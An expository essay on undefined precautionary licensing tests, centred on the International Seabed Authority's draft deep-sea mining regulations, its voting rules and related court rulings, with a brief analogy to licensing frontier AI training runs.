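# Undefined precautionary standards as licensing tests for deep-sea mining, other hazardous activities and frontier AI training

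## What a precautionary licensing test is

A precautionary licensing test is a legal condition that lets a regulator approve a hazardous activity only if the plan for it is cautious enough, usually when nobody yet knows how much harm the activity would do. The name comes from the precautionary principle, the idea that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against a serious threat. Many such tests depend on a single undefined word, requiring that the plan be "precautionary" or that it protect people or nature "effectively" or "adequately". United States regulators license nuclear reactors on a finding of "adequate protection", and the International Seabed Authority (ISA), the treaty body that controls mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, has a test of this kind in draft.

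A precautionary licensing test can leave the official who applies it unsure which decision the law requires. Suppose a company wants to collect metal-bearing nodules from the deep seabed, and the law tells the official to approve only if the company's plan is precautionary. Biologists have sampled a small part of the site, and they disagree about how far the sediment stirred up by mining would drift. Studies that might settle the matter would take years, but the company wants an answer now. The official could refuse, approve, approve with conditions, or postpone the decision until the company provides more data. A competent lawyer could probably defend each of these as the precautionary course.

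Anyone who had to license frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would face the same difficulty. A developer produces such a model in a training run, which often takes months and uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust the model's internal numbers to fit its training data and tasks. Much of what the model can do becomes clear only when the developer tests it, during the run or afterwards, so an official who had to approve the run in advance would also have little evidence to go on.

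### Licences, liability and disclosure

A licensing law forbids an activity until an official approves it. Liability law lets a company go ahead without approval but makes it pay if a victim later proves that it caused harm. A duty of disclosure also requires no approval, but the company must tell the regulator or the public what it is doing and what it knows about the risks.

In *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) treat precaution as a matter of degree. They consider a regulation more precautionary the earlier it takes effect and the more tightly it restricts the suspected source of the risk. A licensing requirement ranks near the top of that scale because it takes effect before the activity starts and prohibits the activity unless a licence is granted.

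Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues for making companies prove safety in advance, but concedes that liability lawsuits and informed consent are often appropriate for discrete risks that affect few people. Deep-sea mining does not fit that description well, because the seabed has no residents to sue and compensation would not bring back a species. The European Environment Agency's *Protecting early warners and late victims* gives priority to laws that catch risks before they cause harm, with other legal tools in support.

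Licensing also changes the effect of delay. An official who waits for better science lets an activity continue if it needs no permission, but keeps it from going ahead in the meantime if it needs a licence. This matters for interpreting the precautionary principle, because its best-known wording is about delay.

### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because drivers know in advance what the law allows and police need little judgment to enforce it. "Drive safely" is a standard, because a court decides later, case by case, whether 50 was safe on a wet road at dusk. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question. A statute can give a regulator two pages of factors to consider and still contain only a standard,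 if nothing in those pages determines the answer.

"Approve only if the plan is precautionary" is a standard, but officials decide what it requires at an unusual time, after the legislature has passed the law and before mining begins. The driver guesses what a standard requires and risks a fine, whereas the applicant pays for surveys and a plan based on a guess and learns what "precautionary" meant when the decision arrives. A rule for the same activity might require officials to refuse any plan whose sediment plume would spread over more than 500 square kilometres (an invented figure). Scientists could still dispute the forecast, but they would know that they had to forecast the plume's area.

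### The Rio wording

The usual source for the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which 172 countries adopted by consensus. Under it, states are to apply the "precautionary approach" widely, as far as their capabilities allow. If an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, a government may not cite the lack of "full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective steps against environmental degradation.

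The second sentence of Principle 15 bars governments from using incomplete evidence as a reason to delay precautions. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out how little this demands, since someone who takes no precautions still complies as long as they do not cite scientific uncertainty in their defence. Our official could approve the nodule mine because the world needs cobalt, never mention the gaps in the biology, and still comply. The duty to apply the approach "widely" does not clearly require more, because Principle 15 does not otherwise describe the approach. Wiener and Rogers similarly argue that, since science never reaches full certainty, the wording rebuts the claim that regulators must wait for proof but does not specify what they should do instead.

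The wording has a further gap when applied to a licence. It bars uncertainty as a reason for postponing protective measures but does not specify the measures. They could include refusing the licence, requiring a monitoring programme or allowing only a smaller first phase of mining, and the reference to cost-effectiveness may even favour the milder options. The International Seabed Authority's secretariat read it in roughly this way in *Implementing the precautionary approach to activities in the Area* (2019), taking it to mean that activities whose effects are scientifically unknown may proceed if appropriate checks and risk-reduction measures are in place. That reading fits the text, but an official could also refuse the mine because the data were too thin without breaching Principle 15, which does not forbid using uncertainty as a reason for refusal.

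Makgill, Jaeckel and MacMaster (2024) think the complaint of vagueness is out of date. In *Implementing the Precautionary Approach for Seabed Mining*, they review court decisions and state practice and conclude that the obligations are reasonably well understood, above all the obligation to act early against environmental damage. They may well be right about that obligation. But the licensing decision turns on how much harm to risk, and they agree that science cannot settle this because it depends on the relative value people place on seabed minerals and the marine environment.

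The rest of the Declaration does not fill the gap. Principle 10 deals with public access to information and Principle 13 with liability. Principle 17 comes closest to licensing. It requires an environmental impact assessment for activities that are likely to do significant harm and need a national authority's decision, but it sets no test for that decision.

### The Wingspread wording

In January 1998, 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in the United States, and agreed on a stronger text. The text, reproduced in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), states that "precautionary measures should be taken" when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. It also puts the burden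 of proof, the duty to establish a fact or lose, on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

The Wingspread text drops Rio's conditions that the harm be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. It also calls for action under uncertainty, where Rio said only that uncertainty was a bad reason to wait. The largest change for licensing is that the proponent now bears the burden of proof. On the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the proponent has to prove safety up to some threshold. The Network's own wording, that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", sounds like a demand for certainty that no miner could meet, but the encyclopedia treats that reading as a common misconception. The Wingspread text does not set the threshold, so it still has to be decided.

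Writers on the subject usually call the Rio wording "weak" and the Wingspread wording "strong". In a Cato Institute article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the strong version, distinguishes it by the same two features: it isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage, and it reverses the burden of proof. Sachs defends the strong version but would limit it to serious threats. In Sachs's definition, regulation is the default response to these threats under uncertainty, and whoever proposes the activity has to overcome that default. Sachs argues that without the word "serious", the principle would require expensive measures against trivial dangers.

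The two labels leave out an intermediate version. Wiener and Rogers distinguish three versions: uncertainty does not justify inaction, uncertainty justifies action, and uncertainty requires a ban until the proponent shows that the risk is acceptable. They place the first Wingspread sentence in the second version. It belongs there, Turner and Hartzell explain, because it does not by itself imply any shift in the burden of proof, or even identify who must take the measures. Only the next sentence shifts the burden.

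Licensing looks like the strong version put into practice, and Sachs cites it as evidence that strong precaution is not unusual. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews new drugs before companies may sell them. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. (Congress amended the Act in 2016, after Sachs wrote.) Licensing does not always match the strong version, though, because a statute can require a licence and still put the burden of proof on the regulator, for instance by ordering approval unless the regulator finds that the activity is dangerous.

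### The parts of a test, and how each can be blank

The many versions of the precautionary principle share a structure, which the philosopher Neil Manson set out in 2002 in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*. Each has the form "if D and K, then R". D is the damage condition, which describes the harm; K is the knowledge condition, which describes how much is known about the link between the activity and the harm; and R is the remedy, or response. Different choices of D, K and R give different principles, from "fund more research if there is some evidence of serious harm" to "ban anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe".

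Per Sandin had reached a similar structure in *Dimensions of the Precautionary Principle* (1999), after collecting nineteen versions of the principle. His four dimensions are threat, uncertainty, action and command, and the first three correspond closely to Manson's parts. Command is the force of the instruction, meaning whether an official *may*, *should* or *must* take precautions. In a licensing statute, this can matter more than the rest of the sentence, because an official who must "have regard to" precaution can consider it and approve the application anyway.

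A drafter can leave any of these parts undefined. Turner and Hartzell find all three of Manson's slots vague in the Wingspread text. On damage, they ask whether someone who uses a little weed killer in a kitchen garden harms the environment. On knowledge, they describe a threshold problem. The principle covers every risky activity if the slightest hint of danger is enough, but if the law requires solid evidence, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was written for.

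Their discussion of the remedy is the most useful part for licensing. They argue that a "precautionary measure" can mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, or arranging in advance to repair it. A nodule company could offer a collector less prone to leaks, a smaller mining area and a restoration fund, each of which fits one of these meanings. An opponent who thinks precaution means leaving the nodules where they are would not consider any of these measures precautionary.

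Unlike a general principle, a licensing test must also specify who decides and who bears the burden of proof. If the acceptable level of harm is a value judgment, as Makgill and colleagues hold, a panel of mining engineers and a panel of marine ecologists may reach opposite decisions on the same evidence without either making a scientific mistake. The burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the evidence in the nodule application is too thin to show either that the plan is safe or that it is dangerous. The application would fail under "approve only if satisfied that the plan is safe" but succeed under "approve unless satisfied that the plan is dangerous".

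The table below sets the two declarations beside the bare test that the official was given at the start.

| Part | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread statement | "Approve only if the plan is precautionary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Serious or irreversible damage | Any harm to health or the environment | Blank |
| Knowledge | Less than full certainty; no minimum | A "threat", with some causal links unproved; no minimum | Blank |
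| Response | Cost-effective measures, unspecified | Precautionary measures, unspecified | Refusal if the plan fails; contents of a passing plan blank |
| Command | States "shall" apply the approach, according to their capabilities | Measures "should" follow | The official must refuse a plan that fails |
| Decider | Each state | An open, democratic process; no named body | The licensing official |
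| Burden of proof | Blank | On the proponent; standard of proof blank | On the applicant, if "only if" implies as much; standard of proof blank |

The bare test is more definite than the declarations about who decides and what the consequence is. It names a decider and requires refusal, which neither declaration prescribes. It is less definite about the damage and knowledge conditions, which even Rio describes briefly. Sachs expects legislation to fill these gaps. A statute might require proof of "no substantial risk", proof that benefits outweigh risks, or compliance with safety standards fixed beforehand. "No substantial risk" is itself a standard, so an official would still have to decide what counts as substantial.

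## How the International Seabed Authority would decide a mining application

Several bodies would share the job that the nodule example gives to one official. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction (the "Area") is the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority administers it from Kingston, Jamaica. A company that wants to mine there needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the Authority. To apply, it submits a plan of work setting out how it would mine and limit the damage. The Legal and Technical Commission, which has 41 experts, assesses the plan and advises the Council, whose 36 member states decide.

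The Authority adopted its first rules for exploration in 2000, and 21 exploration contracts were in force in March 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report on the July 2026 meetings, *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). It has not finished its rules for exploitation, meaning commercial mining. In July, delegates negotiated over the June 2026 revision of the Authority's *Draft regulations on exploitation of Mineral resources in the Area* (2026). In a clean copy of the previous revision, which the Authority issued in February, the secretariat reminded delegates that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Square brackets mark wording still in dispute, and they surround much of the environmental text.

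### What the treaties require

Article 145 of the Convention requires the measures necessary to ensure "effective protection for the marine environment from harmful effects" that may arise from mining. The Authority must adopt rules for this purpose, including rules to prevent damage to marine plants and animals. The Convention defines neither "effective" nor "harmful". A nodule collector removes the animals that live on the nodules, so a literal reading of Article 145 would rule out every nodule mine. The Convention also sets up a system for licensing mines, so its drafters must have meant to allow some harm, but Article 145 does not indicate how much.

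Article 145 covers effects that "may arise", so evidence of a plausible risk seems to be enough to call for protective measures.

Article 162(2)(x) requires the Council to close an area to mining where "substantial evidence indicates the risk of serious harm to the marine environment". This fills all three of Manson's slots: the damage is serious harm, the knowledge condition is substantial evidence and the remedy is closure. The article is more definite than Article 145 but less precautionary. Substantial evidence is hard to gather about a place few biologists have sampled, so the Council would find it hardest to close the areas scientists know least about.

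Under Article 6 of Annex III to the Convention, the Authority must approve a plan of work that conforms to the Convention and the Authority's rules, apart from a few listed exceptions, such as a plan for a closed area or one that would give a state a monopoly. The Council has no general power to refuse a conforming plan because its members are uneasy about mining. It can reject a plan on precautionary grounds only if the regulations make precaution a requirement.

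### From application to recommendation

When the nodule company files its plan, the Authority's Secretary-General acknowledges it within 7 days and has 45 days to notify the company of anything missing. Several delegations want this check to cover only whether the documents are there, leaving their quality to the Commission. Once the file is complete, the Secretary-General opens a consultation with all states and "stakeholders", which the draft defines broadly enough to include anyone with any kind of interest in the mine. The company must answer the comments in writing and may revise its plans. The Commission then adds its own comments, and the company responds to those too. Finally, the Commission publishes a report on the environmental plans, in which it must explain why it disregarded any comments.

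As a further precondition, delegates agreed in July 2026 that the Commission should consider an application only if the Council has adopted a regional environmental management plan for the area and type of mineral involved. Such a plan covers a whole region of seabed and sets aside zones for protection. Delegates did not agree on what should happen if the plan is under review when the application arrives. Some would make the company wait, while others pointed out that a plan under review is still in force.

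Draft regulation 12 governs the assessment. The Commission takes applications in the order they arrive, and the June text has bracketed deadlines of 120, 180 and 270 days for its report. Under a bracketed provision, it may consult outside experts where its members lack the knowledge. Under another, if a company does not supply information the Commission has requested, the Commission would decide on what it already has. Under regulation 14, the Commission can ask for changes to the plan, and the company then has 90 days to accept or reject them or propose something else.

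The criteria in Regulation 13 cover the company's finances, technical ability, past record and ties to the sponsoring state. They also require its plan to benefit humankind, show reasonable regard for other uses of the sea such as cables and fishing, protect human life and cultural heritage, and provide for effective protection of the marine environment.

If the Commission determines that the company and the plan meet these criteria, under regulation 15 it "shall recommend approval". An earlier alternative used "may", which the secretariat proposed replacing because discretion to withhold a recommendation might conflict with Annex III. Regulation 15 also contains some rules in Kaplow's sense. The Commission must not recommend approval if the company's total area would exceed 75,000 square kilometres for nodules or 1,000 for cobalt-rich crusts, which anyone with a chart can check in advance.

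The draft has a gap where the evidence is too thin to show whether the plan meets the criteria. The Commission must recommend approval if it determines that the plan complies, and must not recommend it if the plan does not comply, but neither duty applies if the Commission cannot tell. Bracketed words would close the gap by also forbidding a favourable recommendation where the Commission "is unable to determine" whether the plan complies. Another bracketed item would do the same where baseline data, the measurements of the site before mining, are inadequate. This wording probably matters more to a cautious regulator than every mention of precaution in the draft, because it settles what the Commission must do when the evidence is insufficient.

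If the Commission is leaning towards refusal, it must send the company its reasons and allow 90 days for a response before making any recommendation. Objectors have no equivalent right when the Commission leans towards approval, although bracketed text would reopen public consultation if the plan is significantly amended. If the Commission recommends approval, it must also send the Council a summary of the uncertainties in the plan and of any disagreement among its members.

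### The environmental test in regulation 13(9)

Paragraph 9 of regulation 13 sets out what the Commission must determine to decide whether an application provides for effective protection. Some of its main items settle much more than others.

| What the plan must do | What the draft offers to decide it |
|---|---|
| Meet regional environmental objectives and thresholds | Regional plans, and threshold values that the Commission is still developing |
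| Rest on "adequate and sufficient" baseline data | A separate standard on baseline studies |
| Give "full effect" to precaution, "as appropriate" | No definition |
| Cause no impacts or effects outside the contract area | A forecast of how far they would spread |
| Allow the Authority to monitor and control the mining effectively | The Commission's judgment |
| Identify uncertainties and manage them "appropriately" | The Commission's judgment |
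| Ensure effective protection of the marine environment | About ten factors to take into account, with no ranking and no cut-off |

The precautionary item requires the plan to demonstrate that it gives "full effect to the precautionary principle or approach as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" may weaken "full effect". They could merely let the Commission choose between "principle" and "approach", which some states regard as different in strength, or they could limit how precautionary the plan must be. The June draft's schedule of definitions defines neither term, so it does not settle which reading is correct.

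Two other regulations mention precaution without defining it. Regulation 2 lists the "precautionary principle or precautionary approach as appropriate" among the principles that are to guide how the regulations are applied. Regulation 44 requires the Authority, sponsoring states and contractors to apply the precautionary approach, with "as appropriate" in brackets. If negotiators keep "as appropriate" but drop the word "principle", the phrase can no longer refer to a choice between two names and can only weaken the duty. Neither regulation specifies what evidence triggers precaution, how much harm is acceptable or what a precautionary plan contains.

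Because regulation 13 refers back to both of these regulations, the company has to satisfy the same undefined principle three times. Its plan must be "consistent with" the principles in regulation 2, comply with those in regulation 44 and give "full effect" to precaution under paragraph 9. The wording probably varies because different groups of negotiators each added precaution to their own part of the text, though a lawyer could argue that three different phrases must impose three different duties.

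The Commission would have some guidance. The Authority's exploration regulations tie the precautionary approach to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the international court for these matters, treated the approach as a legal duty in a 2011 advisory opinion. But Principle 15 does not specify what a precautionary plan must contain. A Commission member might reasonably conclude that a plan is precautionary if it has good baseline data, treats uncertainty honestly and provides for close monitoring. On that reading the precautionary item would add nothing, since the neighbouring items already require all of this. If the item does add something, it might be a margin for error or a smaller first phase of mining, but the text mentions neither.

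The ban on effects outside the contract area is much closer to a rule, and it could be the strictest item on the list. One definition of "Environmental Effect" in the schedule covers "any consequences in the Marine Environment", including indirect and temporary ones. Under that definition, even a little sediment drifting across the boundary would be enough to fail the plan. A bracketed alternative covers only "material" consequences, so whether the plume forecast leads to rejection may depend on which definition the negotiators keep.

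### The circular definition of "effective protection"

The schedule defines "Effective Protection", though not precaution. It means achieving the Authority's strategic environmental goal and objectives, the regional objectives, the environmental thresholds and "the requirements of regulation 13, paragraph 9". But paragraph 9 is itself the test of effective protection, so the definition is partly circular. Paragraph 9 is also partly circular on its own, because the Commission has to decide whether an application provides for effective protection by determining, among other things, whether the plan ensures effective protection.

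The rest of the definition refers to a strategic goal and a set of objectives. The goal, in a draft regulation that is itself in brackets, is to sustain "ecosystem integrity", roughly the ability of an ecosystem to keep its natural processes and its variety of life. The objectives include preventing the loss of biological diversity and preventing changes in the distribution, abundance, behaviour or productivity of species. Negotiators have not decided whether the second of these covers "significant" changes or "any discernible" ones. A carefully planned mine might avoid significant changes across a large region, but it is hard to see how any mine could avoid discernible ones. The objectives also do not specify the area over which the Commission should measure these losses, and a loss that is total within the mined strip may be small across an ocean basin.

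The capital letters in paragraph 9 also make it unclear which definition applies. The paragraph refers to "effective Protection", with a capital only on the second word, and the schedule has a separate entry for "Protection". That entry covers any action "designed to reduce or prevent pollution" or other environmental damage, and extends to energy saving and the circular economy. If that entry applies, whether a plan provides Protection depends on what its measures are meant to do, and "effective" is again undefined. This is probably untidy drafting rather than a hidden policy. The secretariat describes the schedule as a compilation of proposals, which the Council had not yet read through when the June draft came out. But if the Council adopted the text as it stands, the company's lawyers would be entitled to raise the point.

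### "Serious harm" and "harmful effects"

The schedule contains two rival definitions of "serious harm", both in brackets. One covers any effect of mining that represents a "significant adverse change in the Marine Environment", as determined under the Authority's rules and based on international standards and scientific information. This definition replaces "serious" with "significant" and leaves the Authority to decide what is significant. Some delegations would insert "unlawful" before "significant". That would also make the definition circular, because whether damage from a mine is lawful depends largely on the Authority's approval.

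Under the alternative, an effect is serious harm if natural recovery is unlikely to repair it "within a reasonable period", or if it impairs populations' ability to replace themselves, degrades a habitat's long-term productivity, or causes a more than temporary loss of species richness or biological diversity. Regional plans and later standards could add further criteria. "Reasonable period" is still a matter of judgment, but biologists could apply the other three criteria.

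The choice between these definitions could decide the nodule company's application. Nodules grow only millimetres in a million years, so animals that depend on them for habitat will not get it back within any period a regulator would consider reasonable. A nodule mine would therefore almost certainly cause serious harm under the ecological criteria, at least where the collector passes, but under the general definition the Authority could find that damage to a small part of a vast plain was not significant.

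In March 2025, delegates agreed to refer to the prevention of "harmful effects" instead of "serious harm", in line with the Convention, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The secretariat's comment in the International Seabed Authority draft records a consensus only that "serious harm" did not belong in the preamble. Either way, the change lowers the harm threshold on paper, because an effect can be harmful without being serious. But the schedule does not define "harmful effects", so the change replaces a term that has two competing definitions with one that has none. Changing the regulations also cannot remove "serious harm" from Article 162 of the Convention, where it is the threshold for closing an area. Regulation 15 bars the Commission from recommending a mine in an area that the Council has closed.

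### Test mining

Testing the machinery at sea before anyone decides could reduce the uncertainty. Under regulation 13(9) of the draft, the Commission would examine a test-mining report. It would have to determine whether the test supports the information in the application, whether the company ran it under appropriate conditions, and whether it "did not cause harmful effects on the Marine Environment". In July, Belgium, China and Germany, which lead the working group on the subject, described test mining as a smaller-scale trial of the equipment during the exploration phase. It would give a first understanding of the impacts and supply field data for the environmental impact assessment.

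The condition that the test must cause no harmful effects is awkward because regulators want the test in order to learn what harm mining does, and a test that finds some would count against the application. That may be right if the harm is bad enough, but "harmful effects" is undefined, and a company could best protect itself by running a test too small to show much. One proposed definition of test mining would exclude any trial that caused harmful effects. Under another, companies would test single components, then a small integrated system, and finally the whole system over a limited area and time. The staged version seems better for learning about mining's effects, because each trial can show whether the next is safe to run.

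The draft also provides for pilot mining, in which a contractor operates the complete system under an exploitation contract before commercial production starts. This would be the most informative trial, but it would come after the Council had approved the plan of work. Delegates disagreed about how firmly to control the step from pilot to production. Some wanted a separate Council decision, while others considered it a scientific matter for the Commission alone. One delegation wanted the Authority to be able to suspend, end or require changes to a plan of work if the pilot results breached environmental thresholds. Without a power like that, the Authority would learn from pilot mining but have little chance to act on what it learned.

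The other objection, from one delegate, was that two separate tests would be too expensive, and that delegate preferred a single feasibility test. Many other delegates would exempt companies whose technology has already been proven elsewhere. Delegates who wanted very few exemptions replied that the same machine can have quite different effects at different sites. This is a strong reply because the deep seabed varies so much and scientists have sampled so little of it.

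### How the Council votes

The Commission's recommendation then goes to the Council. The Council's voting rule comes from the 1994 Agreement, which revised the Convention's mining provisions to meet the objections of industrialised countries. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority in each of the Council's chambers, vote to disapprove it. If the Council takes no decision within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

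Three of the four chambers have four members each: large consumers or importers of the minerals, states that have invested most in seabed mining, and large exporters of those minerals. The fourth consists of the developing countries among the other 24 members. Suppose all 36 members vote, and 34 of them vote to reject the nodule plan. The other two are both in the investors' chamber. The opponents make up far more than two thirds of the Council, but they have only two of the four votes in that chamber, which is not a majority, so the plan is approved.

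The Commission decides by a simple majority when it votes, so 21 of its 41 members are always enough for a recommendation. In the extreme case, 21 experts who think a plan gives full effect to precaution "as appropriate" would prevail over 34 governments that think it does not. The Convention calls for expertise in fields such as mining, oceanography, environmental protection, economics and law, but that expertise does not make the experts better judges than governments of how much harm is acceptable.

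If the Commission recommends refusal or makes no recommendation, the Council may still approve the plan, but only by a two-thirds majority with no chamber opposed. This makes the gap in regulation 15 more important. If the Commission makes no recommendation because it cannot tell whether a plan complies, the company needs 24 votes, assuming every member takes part. If the Commission instead resolves its doubts in the company's favour, opponents need 24 votes and a majority in every chamber to block the plan.

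Such lopsided votes may never happen, because the Council usually works by consensus. But members negotiate knowing how a vote would turn out, and the Council tends to follow the Commission. In July 2026 the Council extended three exploration contracts, as the Commission had recommended. One belonged to Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of The Metals Company. An inquiry into the subsidiary's possible breaches of its obligations was still open, and several states insisted that the extension did not prejudge it.

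The regulations cannot change the voting rule, because they are subject to the treaties. When delegations asked to delete a draft paragraph on automatic approval after 60 days, the secretariat deleted it but reminded the Council that the same provision still applies under the 1994 Agreement. Another draft paragraph would require the Council to disapprove a plan if any requirement of regulation 13 "is not fulfilled". To do so, the Council would have to decide that the Commission was wrong, which would still require two thirds of the votes and a majority in each of the four chambers.

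The Convention requires the Council to adopt the regulations by consensus, so a single member can block them by formally objecting. Once the regulations are in force, even nearly the entire Council may be unable to stop a mine that the Commission has recommended. States that worry about mining therefore have most of their influence now, while the wording is still open. This helps explain why they argue for years over phrases such as "any discernible".

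### The pause and the case for finishing the rules

By the end of the July 2026 meetings, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo joined during the session. Their main argument is that scientists know too little about deep-sea ecosystems to allow an informed decision, and that some of the damage would be permanent. Surangel Whipps, the president of Palau, argued that pausing is a form of leadership when uncertainty is deep and the consequences may be irreversible. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, called the draft "fundamentally unfit for adoption".

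A bracketed paragraph of draft regulation 2 would create something like a pause on mining. Mining could start only once the Authority had adopted three sets of technical standards and guidelines, and once it was "demonstrable, in the view of the Commission and Council" that mining could go ahead with effective protection of the marine environment. Earlier versions required scientific evidence that mining would cause no significant and harmful changes, but most delegations did not regard them as a basis for consensus. The remaining version requires "effective protection", so its strictness would depend on the same unsettled definitions as the licensing test.

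Nauru, which the Bulletin calls Naoero and which sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources, denies that the treaties provide any basis for a moratorium and says the precautionary approach does not permit an indefinite ban. Japan says the Convention clearly requires the Authority to complete the regulations, and Uganda said a regulatory framework is meant to enable mining, not defer it forever. The treaties give these states some support, because the Convention sets up the Authority to organise mining as well as to protect the seabed from it, and Annex III requires the Authority to approve plans that conform.

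A pause "until the gaps are filled" could also slow the work that fills them, unless governments pay for more of it, because much of the data on the mining areas comes from exploration companies. Sissel Eriksen, who chairs the Commission, reported that many of these companies were spending much less than they had projected and that they blamed the lack of exploitation rules, though they have an interest in giving that explanation. Eriksen also reported that many companies needed to explain better how their studies would contribute to baseline data, so faster exploration would not automatically supply the missing evidence.

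An American subsidiary of The Metals Company has applied to mine under United States law, and supporters of regulations and of a moratorium both cite the threat of mining outside the Authority. China argued that agreed regulations would be the most effective answer to unilateral mining, while Greenpeace called a global moratorium the clearest way to isolate it. Neither step would bind the United States, which has not joined the Convention, so they disagree largely about which would put more political pressure on companies and their backers.

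Mining can stay paused without a formal vote while the regulations are unfinished, but the pause may not last. Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company intends to apply can demand that the Council complete the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application on the basis of the treaties and any provisional rules. States dispute whether this leaves the Council free to refuse. Nauru made the demand in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023. An application filed before the regulations are ready could force the Commission to apply Article 145 without a list of criteria. Blocking the regulations is therefore also risky for states that want strict protection.

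The Council made progress on test mining, regional plans and monopolies at its July session. It asked the secretariat to circulate a draft roadmap for the remaining work by 31 October 2026, invited written comments until the end of December, and scheduled its next session for 8 to 19 March 2027. Nauru complained that there was still no clear deadline for adoption, while Malawi wanted the roadmap tied to completing the substance rather than to a date. Delegates also began to discuss the schedule of definitions. The terms the Bulletin lists from that discussion all begin with B or C, from "beneficial ownership registry" to "cumulative environmental effects", so delegates had not yet reached "effective protection" or "serious harm".

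## What evidence triggers precaution, and who must then prove safety

The Authority's draft regulations do not specify how much evidence of danger calls for precaution, or how sure the Commission must be that a plan is safe. Judges have had to answer similar questions because courts must decide the disputes brought to them. The most useful answers come from an advisory opinion on seabed mining, a European judgment about an antibiotic in animal feed and an Australian judgment about mobile-phone antennas.

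### Seabed mining and "plausible indications"

In March 2010 Nauru asked the Authority's Secretary-General to seek an advisory opinion on how far a state is liable for the mining company it sponsors. Nauru was sponsoring Nauru Ocean Resources, and Tonga was sponsoring Tonga Offshore Mining. According to the American Society of International Law, Nauru had assumed it could limit its liability, and warned that developing countries would be shut out of seabed mining if they could not limit theirs.

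In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) said that a sponsoring state must do its utmost to make the company it sponsors obey the rules, but does not have to guarantee that the company will. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence.

The Chamber then made precaution part of that duty. The exploration regulations already required sponsors to apply Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, but the Chamber held that the duty exists even where those regulations do not apply. It arises where scientific evidence about an activity's possible harm is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and a state that disregards those risks breaches it.

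This trigger is low enough that the nodule company's site would easily meet it. Biologists disagree about the sediment plume, but some have plausible grounds for thinking it would drift a long way. The trigger may also be lower than the Rio Declaration's. The Chamber noted that Principle 15 covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, but it left those words out when it described due diligence. It may have assumed they applied, but a cautious state would not rely on that.

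It is less clear what the state must then do. It must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent damage, and the Chamber expected more diligence for riskier activities, so more for commercial mining than for exploration. The Chamber also expected the standard to change as knowledge improves, but it did not assign a burden of proof when it discussed precaution. A state that insisted on baseline surveys, an impact assessment and close monitoring could reasonably claim to have done its duty, and the mine would go ahead. The Chamber was answering general questions, so it never had to decide whether a particular mining plan was precautionary enough.

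The precaution required may even depend on the sponsoring state. Because Principle 15 refers to states' capabilities, the ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber accepted that the duty may be stricter for developed states than for developing ones, depending on the science and technology available to each. The same nodule-mining plan might then satisfy the duty under one sponsor but not another. That is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's concern about sponsors "of convenience", states that companies choose in the hope of lighter regulation.

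### An antibiotic in animal feed

European farmers used to add small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals gain weight faster. Doctors treated people with antibiotics of the same class, and some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would develop resistance and pass it on to humans. Denmark banned the additive after its veterinary laboratory reported this danger. But in July 1998 the European scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and considered a full risk assessment impossible without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, which the committee said added nothing new.

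In December 1998 the EU Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, sued to annul the ban and asked for it to be suspended while the case ran. A judge refused the suspension in 1999 because, according to a release by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the risk could not be ruled out and the consequences for public health would be very serious.

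The final judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), required more than a risk that nobody could rule out. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), an authority may not act on "mere conjecture" or aim for zero risk. It must first obtain a scientific assessment, as thorough as the urgency allows, and then make a political decision about how much risk society should accept. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the EU Council needed sufficient scientific indications that a risk existed, but did not have to prove that the risk was real or how serious it was.

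Pfizer lost its case against the EU Council, which it had accused of pursuing zero risk and putting politics before science. The court treated the committee's opinion as advice, which the Council could reject if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific level. The judges noted that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible and saw no duty to wait for more research. In a companion case, they upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, because enough was known about related drugs, even though the committee had given no opinion on it.

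These facts suggest that the rule against conjecture is less strict than it sounds. The responsible experts had found the evidence on virginiamycin insufficient, but the ban survived because other studies supported a link. The EU Council could overrule its scientists if it explained why, whereas the voting rule leaves the Authority's Council little chance of rejecting a plan that its Commission has recommended.

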